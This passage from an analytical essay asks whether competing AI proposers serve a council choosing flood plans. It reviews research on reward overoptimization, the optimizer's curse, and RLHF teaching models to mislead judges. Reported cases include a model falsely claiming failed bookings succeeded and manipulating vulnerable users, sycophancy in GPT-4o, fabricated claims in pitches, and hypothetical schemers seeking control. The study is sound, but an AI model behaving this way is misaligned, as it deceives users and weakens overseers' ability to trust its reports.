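Some weighted average of the systems' utilities, shifted by a constant, is never more than ε away from the user's utility. The set of all weighted averages of the systems' utilities is called their convex hull. No single system's utility has to be close to the user's, and she doesn't have to know the weights.

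Collina and colleagues illustrate the condition with a doctor who consults several medical AI models. Each model's utility is the patient's benefit plus a bonus when the doctor prescribes a drug made by the model's own company. Suppose there are three companies with one drug each, and the bonus is 0.3. Averaged over the three models, every drug gets a bonus of 0.1. Setting c to −0.1 removes this bonus and leaves exactly the doctor's own utility, so ε is 0.

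This works because the models' biases cancel out. They don't if one company has no model, because its drug then gets no bonus. Prescribing nothing gets no bonus either, since no company sells it. With that option included, the average favours the drugs over no treatment by 0.1. The best choice of c halves that gap, so ε is 0.05. Flood plans could have the same problem if every proposer wants the city to build something.

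Collina and colleagues prove three main results. In each, the developers first fix how their systems will converse, and the user then responds.

**When an aligned system could teach the user her best action.** Suppose a perfectly aligned AI system could lead the user to discover the best thing to do. Then in every equilibrium among the misaligned systems, she does at most 2ε worse than she would with the aligned one. The argument runs as follows:

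1. In equilibrium, no system gains by switching to the conversation that a perfectly aligned system would have.
2. The user acts on what she learns and doesn't care who told her, so the switch would lead to the same outcome whichever system made it.
3. By each system's own utility function, then, that outcome is no better than the present one. The same must be true of their weighted average.
4. The weighted average is within ε of the user's utility (apart from the constant) in both outcomes, so the aligned outcome can be better for her by 2ε at most.

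If the doctor can also choose no treatment, 2ε is 0.1, so she might prescribe a drug when doing nothing would have been better by up to 0.1.

When the user is less than perfectly rational, she reports her current estimates honestly as the conversation goes on, then chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(λ × estimated utility). A higher λ means she picks the best-looking action more reliably. She only needs to learn roughly how good each action is. Her loss is at most the sum of 2ε, a term for errors in her estimates, and ln(number of actions)/λ. The result also requires her information and the systems' information to overlap enough to be partial substitutes.

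This is closer to a real person, but the guarantee is weak in practice. For ten actions, the formulas require about 600 trillion rounds of conversation to ensure that her estimates are within 0.1 with 95% probability. The theorem guarantees only this worst-case figure, though real conversations might do far better.

In Collina and colleagues' best-AI selection game, the user works out how well she would do with each system alone, then uses only the best one. In equilibrium, she again does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned system, and this time the result requires no further assumptions about what she can learn. If she were doing worse than that, she would pick any system that switched to the aligned conversation. By the same averaging argument, at least one system would prefer that outcome, so this could not be an equilibrium. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion*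 (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) had already found that a receiver who picks one sender gets the full benefit of the senders' information if the senders are slightly unsure of each other's preferences.

The systems also have to take account of each other. Collina and colleagues give a counterexample with a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The two lawyers' utilities add up to the judge's, so the condition holds. But if each lawyer plans as though the other did not exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, and the defence reveals just enough to get half of guilty defendants acquitted. The judge then gets 5/3 on average instead of 2, the same as she would get by convicting everyone. Proposers with opposed biases may therefore be of little use if their developers trained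 them separately and never exposed them to rivals.

### Evidence for the convex-hull condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted average of AI systems can match a user better than any single system does. For 1,000 moral scenarios, they had the language model GPT-4.1-mini play an ordinary person and treated its ratings as the user's utility. They then made 100 imperfect copies by giving the model 100 reworded versions of the instructions. The best weighted average of the copies had about 52% less mean squared error than the best single copy. When they used real people's average film ratings as the user's utility, the reduction was 71%. They found similar patterns when they matched individual Americans' survey answers to the opinions of nine language models.

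However, the simple average did badly, and for films it was worse than the best single model. This bears on one reason Collina and colleagues give for expecting the condition to hold, which is that training errors are random. If each system's utility equals the user's plus independent noise, the simple average gets closer to the user's utility as the number of systems grows. For ten actions and ten states, their formula gives about 415 systems for a 95% chance of keeping ε below 0.1. The film results suggest that the models' errors were not independent, and proposers trained on the same kinds of human approval would probably share errors too. The experiments also measure average error, while ε in the theorems is the largest error for any action and state.

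They also simulated the selection game with five or six systems and small tables of utilities. Each system started with the advice that suited it best, and the user picked the system whose advice served her best. The others then took turns making new offers, each of which had to improve the outcome for both the user and the system making it. The user's utility never fell below the theoretical guarantee and was often well above it. In most cases, going from one system to two already helped her significantly.

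### Choosing by expected value or by impression

Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes a user who forms correct beliefs and acts optimally on them. In both the theorem and the simulations, she correctly calculates how well each system would serve her. Her good outcome in the selection game depends mostly on this assumption. Suppose the systems were rewarded only for being chosen, as proposers rewarded for approval are. If the user always picked the system that was best for her, any losing system could win by offering something better, until no system could improve on the winner's offer. She would then do as well as with a perfectly aligned system, even without the convex-hull condition.

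If she picks by impression, the proof fails at the step where she must notice that a system has switched to the aligned conversation and choose it for that reason. The embankments' proposer was already offering the council the best plan, worth 60, but lost the contract because the council thought the barrier was worth 70.

Small errors in the user's estimates do limited harm. If her estimate of each system may be wrong by up to η in either direction, she is sure to notice an improvement only when it is larger than 2η. A small change to the proof then shows that she loses at most 2ε or 2η, whichever is larger. If the biases balance perfectly and her estimates are accurate to within 2 points out of 100, she loses at most 4 points.

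But η can vary for the same user, because it depends on how far the best persuader can move her estimate from the truth. Proposers who compete for her approval have a reason to find out how far that is. Adding proposers might lower ε by adding different biases, but also raise η because they try more ways to impress her.

A user can keep η low if she can try each system on many similar tasks and see how they turn out. Collina and colleagues suggest something like this when they say she might sign a contract with one provider after an evaluation period. A traveller could compare itineraries this way within a year or two. A city that builds one flood defence in fifty years cannot, so it has to estimate each plan's value from the documents and from what rival proposers say about them.

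## Whether selecting plans gives proposers a motive, or only training does

A proposer that searches for weaknesses in the council's judgement must have a motive to win, or at least act as though it does. It isn't obvious where an AI system would get that motive, since picking one plan and discarding the rest does not change the systems that wrote them.

### Whether a proposer wants anything

In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler says that large language models "are not agents that seek goals". They produce varied outputs on request, and people discard most of them. Drexler doesn't say what this means for incentives, but such a system would presumably lose nothing if its plan were rejected. It has no fee at stake, and it will write its next plan just as it would have if this one had been chosen. In *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, he adds that there are far more kinds of intelligent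 system than kinds of mind, and that intelligence is a property, like the capacity to solve problems.

In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected to an earlier version of this idea. He imagined Drexler proposing to split AI into separate services, none of which pursues its own goals. Soares replied that either the services would "fail to capture the heart of intelligence", and so be irrelevant, or one of them would have enough general intelligence to bring the whole alignment problem with it. A proposer that can design a flood barrier, foresee the farmers' lawsuits and plan around both might be that intelligent. Soares doesn't argue for this view at length, and he warns that his imaginary Drexler may not match the real one.

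When the objection came up again in an online discussion of another writer's related proposal, Drexler replied that it confused the AI services model with his separate argument about collusion. That argument does not assume limited intelligence, since he claims that collusion is fragile even among very capable systems. His reply answers the charge that his systems would be too weak to matter, but it doesn't address a single proposer with its own goals, which can slant its plan without help.

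Drexler's description seems to fit a model better if it was trained only to predict text than if developers then trained it to complete tasks. He himself says that agents built from language models are opaque and perhaps a poor starting point for safe AI.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose Drexler is right and no proposer wants anything. The council will still tend to pick a plan it overrates. Let the council's score for each plan be

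score = true value + error

Suppose true value and error vary independently from plan to plan, each following a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The council picks the highest-scoring of sixteen plans.

1. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41.
2. The highest of sixteen draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The winning score is therefore about 1.77 × 1.41, or 2.5.
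3. True value and error vary by the same amount, so each contributes half of the winning score on average. The winner's true value is about 1.25.

The council expects 2.5 and gets 1.25, although it favoured no proposer and no proposer tried to mislead it. Its errors average zero over all sixteen plans, but a plan is more likely to win if the council's error happens to favour it. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. The effect is one explanation for why big projects cost more than expected.

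| Plans to choose from | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Winner's true value if the council made no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Having more plans increases the disappointment, but it also increases the true value of the winning plan. A council with these errors choosing from a hundred plans does as well as a perfect judge choosing from sixteen.

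The curse is weaker when one plan is clearly better than the others. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options, using estimates with a standard deviation of 1. When all three options were equally good, the winner's estimate exceeded its true value by 0.85 on average. According to their 2007 correction, the average excess was 0.54 when the true values were 1 apart and 0.07 when they were 3 apart. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54.

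Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, and to move less reliable estimates further. In the example with sixteen plans, the council should halve every score, which corrects its expectations but leaves the same plan ranked first. The winner can change when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose the barrier scores 3 and the embankments score 2, but the errors have a standard deviation of 2 for the barrier and only ½ for the embankments. Each score should be multiplied by the variance of true value divided by the variance of the score, which is 1/5 for the barrier and 4/5 for the embankments. The adjusted scores are 0.6 and 1.6, so the embankments win.

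If errors follow a bell curve, having more plans to choose from never makes the council worse off on average. But suppose one plan in a hundred has an attractive but disastrous feature that gives it a score of 6 and a true value of −3. The council will almost always pick such a plan if it sees one. The winner's average true value is then 0.58 with four plans and 0.62 with sixteen, but −1.25 with a hundred, because the council has a 63% chance of seeing at least one disastrous plan. This drop occurs even though the proposers have no motive.

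### What training adds

Choosing the best of sixteen plans does not by itself change how the proposers write later ones. If the proposers stay the same, a plan drawn at random from the next batch will again have an average true value of 0 and an average error of 0. If developers train the proposers to write plans like the winners, a random plan could improve to an average true value of 1.25, but the council might also overrate it by 1.25, even before selecting among the new plans.

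The second figure is an upper limit because training can pass on only the errors caused by something in the plan, such as a confident tone. Some errors have other causes, such as whether a councillor read the plan before or after lunch, and a proposer can't learn to produce those.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared selection and training directly. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its score as the true value. They then trained smaller reward models on its choices and used these either to pick the best of n answers or to train a language model by reinforcement learning.

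To measure how far each method had moved the answers away from the original model's, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero if the two models give every answer with the same probability, and grows as their probabilities differ more. For best-of-n it has a simple formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For the best of 16 this is ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Writing d for the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the true score R, measured from the original model's average, followed these curves:

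Best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

In both formulas, α represents the early gain and β the loss from optimizing too far. Their values differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model's size and how much data it was trained on. For best-of-n, the true score peaks when d is α/(2β) and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

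For the same divergence, reinforcement learning improved the true score more slowly than best-of-n, and damaged it more slowly too. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods by how far each had raised the reward model's score, they looked much more similar, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak true score. So training on approval was not simply a worse way to get good answers. Its disadvantage for a council is that it can keep changing the proposers for as long as developers keep training them, while choosing among sixteen plans always shifts the result by the same small amount.

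A language model with 6 billion parameters overoptimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion, which counts against the idea that a more capable proposer will exploit its judge more. But Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes. They said their models were not powerful enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their formulas might fail for models that were. They also treated the large reward model as always right, so their figures leave out any fault that human judges would miss, such as the barrier's upkeep.

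In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu, Park and colleagues (2024) extended these results to methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. They judged answers by how often GPT-4 preferred them to human-written ones, and found that the reinforcement-learning formula still fitted well. Correcting for a preference for long answers did not remove the overoptimisation. A developer who trains proposers directly on pairs of winning and losing plans should therefore expect the same problem.

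Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the gain depends on the number of comparisons people have made. In their model, true values follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the average gain is never more than

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the divergence in nats, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given request. If M is large enough not to matter, the limit for the best of sixteen is about 1.92σ. A perfect judge gets 1.77σ, and the council in the example gets 1.25σ.

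The formula implies that more comparisons help, but only slowly. When Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best true score they could reach rose roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only 40%. They found the same pattern for best-of-n and for an approximation of reinforcement learning that reweights existing answers. Because they trained no language model by reinforcement learning, their results are better evidence about selection than about what proposers learn.

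### How much a choice can convey

A commenter under Drexler's essay argued that selection conveys very little about what people want. Reading plans takes time, so people could consider at most about four billion. Choosing one from four billion conveys 32 bits, because 2³² is about 4.3 billion, whereas a plan for an advanced task would contain thousands of bytes. The commenter would rather have people compare plans two at a time and use each answer to improve the next pair. Four billion plans would then yield two billion bits.

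A council that chooses one of sixteen plans conveys only 4 bits, so it can't tell proposers much about what the city needs. The commenter meant this as a criticism, but the same limit also keeps the council from revealing much about its own weaknesses. Feedback that teaches proposers more about the council's preferences could also teach them more about its mistakes.

Selection alone can favour deception only up to a similar limit. Suppose one plan in a thousand contains an elaborate deception, and the council falls for it every time. With sixteen plans to choose from, the winner will contain the deception at most sixteen times in a thousand, because the council can pick it only when a proposer happens to write it.

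Training removes this limit. Suppose developers train the proposers to imitate the winners exactly after each contest. About 1.6% of plans contain the deception after one round of training, 23% after two, and 98% after three. Real training would copy the winners less exactly, and developers might notice the increase. Still, a deception too rare to matter in one contest can become common if each contest shapes the plans in the next.

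### How selection becomes training

The council may not know whether its choices will shape later plans. Most directly, developers can fine-tune a proposer (train it further) on the plans that won, as in rejection sampling. They can also learn which plans won from user logs, which record what people asked for, what the system offered and which version they kept.

A proposer can also learn from its record without any change to its weights. Suppose it keeps notes between contests and has noted that councils prefer costs expressed per household per week. It may then quote 58p instead of £300 million in its next plan, just as it might after training. It could also note that a council rejected a plan because it hid the cost of upkeep, so the effect of keeping notes depends on what councils notice.

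Operators can have much the same effect by keeping the models that win and dropping the rest, which changes the group without changing any individual model. Luck tends to even out over many contests but a consistent slant doesn't, so a city that keeps its most successful proposers may be keeping those whose slant it likes best. One commenter under Drexler's essay was more hopeful, arguing that there would be strong pressure towards honesty because logs preserve what each model wrote and people will stop using a model once they catch it deceiving them. This works for deceptions that people catch, but the city may have used the barrier's proposer for a decade by the time it discovers the barrier's real upkeep.

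These routes can all operate after the city starts using its proposers. But if developers have already trained the proposers for their roles with RLHF, a proposer might play down costs even in a contest that has no effect on it, because doing so earned reward during training.

A prompt can also produce competitive behaviour without any training on wins. If a proposer's instructions say that it is competing against four rivals and only one plan will survive, it may write as a person in that position would, because its training data describes many such people. In an experiment known as the Hunger Game Debate, a prompt alone changed how language models treated their rivals. This fits Drexler's view, since he accepts that a model without goals can simulate characters that have them. But while it is writing the plan, a simulated salesman may cause the council as much trouble as a real one. An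 operator could easily test for this effect by removing the sentence about rivals from the prompt.

### Which motives training would favour

Even if training makes a proposer's plans more flattering, the proposer may not have learned to want to win. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model in 2025 to predict what will motivate an AI system, and one of them restated it in *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*. According to the model, an AI system's actions are driven by "cognitive patterns" inside it, and the patterns that would do most to cause their own selection during training are more likely to influence what the system does once people are using it.

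The restatement describes three kinds of pattern that could do equally well. Applied to a proposer, they would look like this:

- A fitness-seeker wants to be selected, or wants something close to that, such as reward. It plays down upkeep because doing so wins contests.
- A schemer wants something else in the long run, and tries to be selected because that will give it power. It plays down upkeep for the same reason as the fitness-seeker, but only as a step towards its own goal.
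- A kludge is a collection of habits that happened to earn reward. It plays down upkeep because it has come to write that way, and it may flatter the reader for the same reason.

A kludge, a fitness-seeker and a schemer all write the same plans during training, so a developer can't tell them apart by reading the plans. They could behave differently afterwards. If a new council checked upkeep carefully, a kludge might keep understating upkeep and lose. A fitness-seeker would look for a different weakness. A schemer might write an honest plan if that gave it a better chance of controlling the floodgates.

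On this model, a contest whose result never affects the proposers gives no cognitive pattern an advantage over another, so it can't create a motive to win. But a system may already have that motive before it enters the contest. A schemer from earlier training would care whether the council chose its plan, because carrying out the plan would change the world. Soares's objection therefore still matters even if the city does no training.

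The restatement also says that the model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which "might be the dominant cause of AI motivations". Its author expects motivations to change while people are using AI systems, especially if those systems gain better memory, keep learning and can communicate with other copies of themselves. Soares makes a related point by comparing AI systems to humans, who owe many of their abilities to culture and textbooks rather than genes. If either is right, keeping contest results out of training would not be enough to stop proposers from changing.

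### How an experiment could settle the question

The clearest evidence would come from giving identical copies of the same proposers the same planning tasks and changing only what happens after each contest. The experimenters would need to know each plan's true value, which they could do by building the tasks around a simulated city. The judges would see only the plans. Four groups would cover most of the possibilities:

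1. The judges choose a winner, and nothing else happens.
2. The judges choose a winner, and the experimenters train the proposers on the winning plans.
3. The judges choose a winner, but the experimenters train the proposers on plans picked at random. This shows how much of any change comes from extra training of any kind.
4. The judges choose a winner, and the proposers keep a written record of past results without any training.

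In each group, half the prompts would mention rivals and half would not.

The experimenters should measure the losing plans as well as the winning ones. Winning plans will look overrated in every group because of the optimizer's curse, so comparing promises with results for winners alone can't show whether the proposers have changed. If selection alone doesn't change proposers, the judges should overrate the average plan in the first group no more in the hundredth contest than in the first. If training on wins leads proposers to slant their plans, the judges should increasingly overrate the average plan in the second group, and the increase should be larger than in the third. The experimenters would need about 250 independent plans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation between two groups.

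They could then give the trained proposers a new judge with different weaknesses and tell the proposers which faults it tends to miss. The proposers would look more like systems trying to win if they quickly adapted, and more like kludges if they kept their old habits. A schemer could behave either way, so this test would not identify one.

If only the second group's plans became more flattering, a city could keep holding contests as long as the contest results never reached the people who train the proposers. If the fourth group's plans also became more flattering, the city would have to erase the proposers' notes between contests as well, including whatever they had learned about the river.

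## What AI systems learn when they are trained on approval

To test whether training on approval makes proposals better or only more appealing, researchers need tasks where they know the right answer and the judges don't. The right answer stands in for a plan's true value. The best evidence of this kind comes from an experiment with paid human judges.

### Higher approval without better answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave language models two tasks. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem. The researchers then trained the models further by reinforcement learning, using rewards that imitated human approval.

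The experiment used two reward models for the questions. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. The reward for the programs depended on passing the two simplest tests in the dataset, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

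Thirty-five people then judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after the training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
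| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In all three cases, the models became better at winning approval, but the share of correct outputs hardly changed.

Before the training, a model arguing for a wrong answer often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards it invented more convincing quotations and statistics and argued more consistently. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed every test they wrote. One of these passed 27% of the dataset's tests, while the earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58% but failed the first test a student tried. The students made more mistakes on the later programs even though they spent slightly longer on them.

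Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding them for correct answers, or for programs that passed all the tests. Correctness improved, and judges' approval of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused most of the harm, since the training method was otherwise the same. But the models' arguments for their answers were often unconvincing, probably because the reward did not depend on them, and many judges said they were unsure. A proposer rewarded only for results might also write plans that a council finds hard to assess.

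The models were small, and the judges had only three minutes to check an argument about a passage of several thousand words. A council would have months, though a flood plan is also much harder to check. Wen and colleagues did not vary the judges' skill or time, so we can't tell from their figures how quickly the problem shrinks as judges improve. The models also learned to mislead people without competing against a rival, since the judges assessed one output at a time.

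### Learning what the user can't see

Developers can collect thumbs-up ratings from users at almost no expense, which makes the ratings an attractive reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what a model learns from this reward. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play its users. After each round of conversations, they trained Llama to give more replies like those the users had rated highly and fewer like those rated poorly.

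In one setting, a user asks the model to book a trip, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. The simulated users tended to rate the model poorly when it admitted the failure. After a few rounds of training, the model began claiming that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it raised doubts about the trip instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such bad weather.

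The researchers tried to prevent this by having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant stopped lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of travelling, which was harder for the filter to detect. If a city penalised proposers for false upkeep figures, it might similarly get plans that steer the council away from asking about upkeep.

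In another setting, users told the model about temptations such as drug use, as they might tell a therapist. Only 2% of them rewarded it for encouraging the harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving the rest suitable advice. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored about the same as before training. An average over many users, or many councils, could therefore miss a proposer that exploits only a few.

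Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid people who rate its outputs, which gives them a protection that ordinary users lack. A city council also lacks this protection because it publishes its minutes, which a proposer could use to find out which councillor worries about taxes and which about wildlife.

The users in this experiment were simulated, and the researchers instructed them to reward bad behaviour in particular ways. The results therefore show what a model learns from such users, but don't measure how common they are. The findings extended to other models, including one with 27 billion parameters. The models again had no rivals, and each reply was rated separately.

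### Training on the winning pitch

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied something closer to a contest. Their models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign speeches for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each product, candidate or article, the procedure was:

1. One model wrote two versions of the message.
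2. Twenty simulated people, all played by the model GPT-4o-mini, read both versions and chose one. Each had a short biography, and some were film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.
3. The researchers trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred, including the reasoning it had written beforehand, and discarded the other.

A second method, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict what the audience members had said about the two versions. A proposer trained this way would learn the council's reasons as well as its verdict.

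The models had instructions to stay faithful to the source material. The audience saw only the messages, so it couldn't tell when a model had made something up. After training, El and Zou tested the models on new items and had GPT-4o check the messages for five kinds of problem. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem, before training and after training with text feedback.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
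|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist language in speeches | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in speeches | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

Nine of the ten rates rose. The largest relative increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled, though more than 95% of the posts still had none. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell by more than a quarter even though the simulated audience liked the posts slightly more than before.

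"Disinformation" here means any number that the source did not contain. In one example, a post made a small error by giving the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78. The check would miss a false statement that contained no number. The check for populism looks for phrases such as "take back", which can appear in an honest speech. Misrepresentation is closest to what would worry a council. In the paper's example, the trained model claims that a watch case is made of silicone, which the product description does not mention.

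With about 1,000 messages per test, most of the changes are also small enough to be chance. For example, the number of Qwen's pitches containing misrepresentation rose from about 9 to 13. In a rough calculation that treats the messages as independent, the only increase in the table that is clearly too large to be chance is the one in Qwen's social media posts. The next clearest change is Llama's improvement. El and Zou report how much each rate varied over three runs, but those runs repeated only the check, not the training. Still, nine increases out of ten would be unlikely if training had no effect, so the overall pattern is better evidence than most of the individual figures.

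The abstract makes the connection between winning and misbehaving look closer than it was by combining results from different models or training methods. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the sales figure comes from training on winning pitches alone and the deception figure from training with text feedback. With training on winning pitches alone, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures all come from the same model and training method.

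The gains are also measured in percentage points above an even split, while the harms are relative increases. A "7.5% engagement boost" means that the trained model won 57.5% of contests against its earlier self. The accompanying "188.6% more disinformation" means that about three more posts in every hundred contained disinformation.

After training on winning pitches alone, Qwen had the largest relative rise in misrepresentation, 57%, but it won only 50.08% of sales contests against its earlier version, which is almost no improvement. El and Zou report strong correlations between success and misbehaviour in eight of ten cases, but each correlation rests on at most three points, one for the original model and one for each of its two trained versions.

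A repeat of the experiment used an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the country. The trained models again won more often. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18% and populist language by 19%, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by about 6%. The increases in misrepresentation and populist language therefore seem to depend less on the audience. However, the rise in misrepresentation came mostly from one version of Llama.

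El and Zou also asked real people to choose between sales pitches that Llama wrote before and after training with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The reported probability of a difference this large arising by chance is under 1 in 5,000, but this assumes the 925 choices were independent, when they came from 38 people and 49 pairs of pitches. If choices about the same pair had a correlation of even about 0.15, the result would be on the edge of statistical significance. The test gives some support for using the simulation to predict what people prefer, but it did not measure whether the false claims persuaded anyone.

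The two competing versions always came from the same model, so no model trained against a separate rival. The method is rejection sampling with two candidates, which developers also use when AI systems aren't competing. The study is evidence about training on an audience's choices, but it can't show whether competition made the effect worse.

### Approval in real products

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later. The updated model was too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

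The GPT-4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. The company called this an early assessment, and it had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the ratings may not be the only cause. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's admission in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

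Approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the company's tests before release measured flattery specifically, and OpenAI went with the users. A council that adopts the most popular plan despite an engineer's vague misgivings would be making the same kind of decision. OpenAI could reverse its choice within days, but the council's would be harder to undo because the city would already have started building.

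Developers compete for approval more directly on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. A user types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, and the site ranks models by these votes. Wen and colleagues warn that such votes often come from anonymous, untrained people who spend very little time on each comparison.

In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, on LMArena's leaderboard, and it reached second place. The public version ranked far lower. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised its entry to appeal to voters. The difference in rank shows how much the customisation helped, but not whether it made the answers less accurate.

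Singh and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that private testing on the site gave some developers an unfair advantage. They found that Meta had tested 27 variants privately before releasing Llama 4. Because of the optimizer's curse, the highest score among 27 equally good variants would be about two standard errors too high on average. A developer could therefore rise in the ranking by entering more variants and publishing only the best score, without training any of them on the votes.

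LMArena corrects for appealing presentation with a method called style control, which adds features such as an answer's length, headings, lists and bold text to the Bradley–Terry model. The model can then estimate their effect on votes separately from the rest of the answer's appeal. A council could do something similar if it had records of many past choices. But the method can correct only for features that someone has thought to measure, and it can't account for a drawback that voters never noticed.

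### When training to persuade seemed to help

Not every experiment of this kind has found that optimizing for persuasion lowers quality. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) had language models debate questions about a text that the judge, also a language model, could not see. They improved the written instructions that told each debater what strategy to use, such as using logic, flattering the opponent or inventing data, but did not train the models themselves.

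The experiment began with 35 debate strategies in seven families. After each round of debates, the worse half of almost every family was dropped, and a language model wrote new strategies based on the survivors. This process ran for twenty rounds under each of two scoring rules. The persuasion rule scored a strategy on how often it won debates, whether or not its side was right. The truth rule scored pairs of strategies on how often the judge reached the correct answer after hearing both.

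The researchers compared the judge's accuracy on the questions used to develop the strategies with its accuracy on new ones. A large drop would mean that the strategies had adapted too closely to the original questions. The drop was smaller under the persuasion rule in ten of twelve comparisons, by up to 13.94 percentage points. Accuracy on the new questions was also often as good or better under that rule.

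The difference was largest for the smallest of three models, when it had developed its strategies on only three questions. With so few, the truth rule could easily favour strategies that happened to suit those questions. With 100 questions, the difference for the same model was about half a point, and the truth rule did better for the middle-sized model.

The persuasion rule also favoured some strategies that a council would not want. In an example run, strategies based on logic led for most of the twenty rounds, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. For this reason, the paper warns against using persuasion as the only goal.

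Reedi and colleagues say that competitive pressure made the debaters' reasoning more transferable. However, their debaters competed as individuals under one rule and shared a score under the other, so the advantage could have come from the change in goal or the change in the amount of competition. Their debaters also faced an opponent who had read the same text, while the models in the experiment by Wen and colleagues argued alone. This difference may help explain why the results differ, and experiments on debate as a remedy for reward hacking test that explanation more directly.

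### How to isolate competition

To separate the effect of competition, an experimenter would keep the judge, the tasks and the amount of training the same, and change only what a proposer has to do to earn its reward. The tasks could come from the simulated city described earlier, with the judge scoring every plan separately. Three copies of the same model would then train under different rules:

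1. A plan earns the reward if its score passes a fixed mark.
2. A plan earns the reward if its score passes a mark that the experimenter keeps raising, so that half the plans always pass.
3. A plan earns the reward if its score beats that of a plan from another model, which is also training on its own wins.

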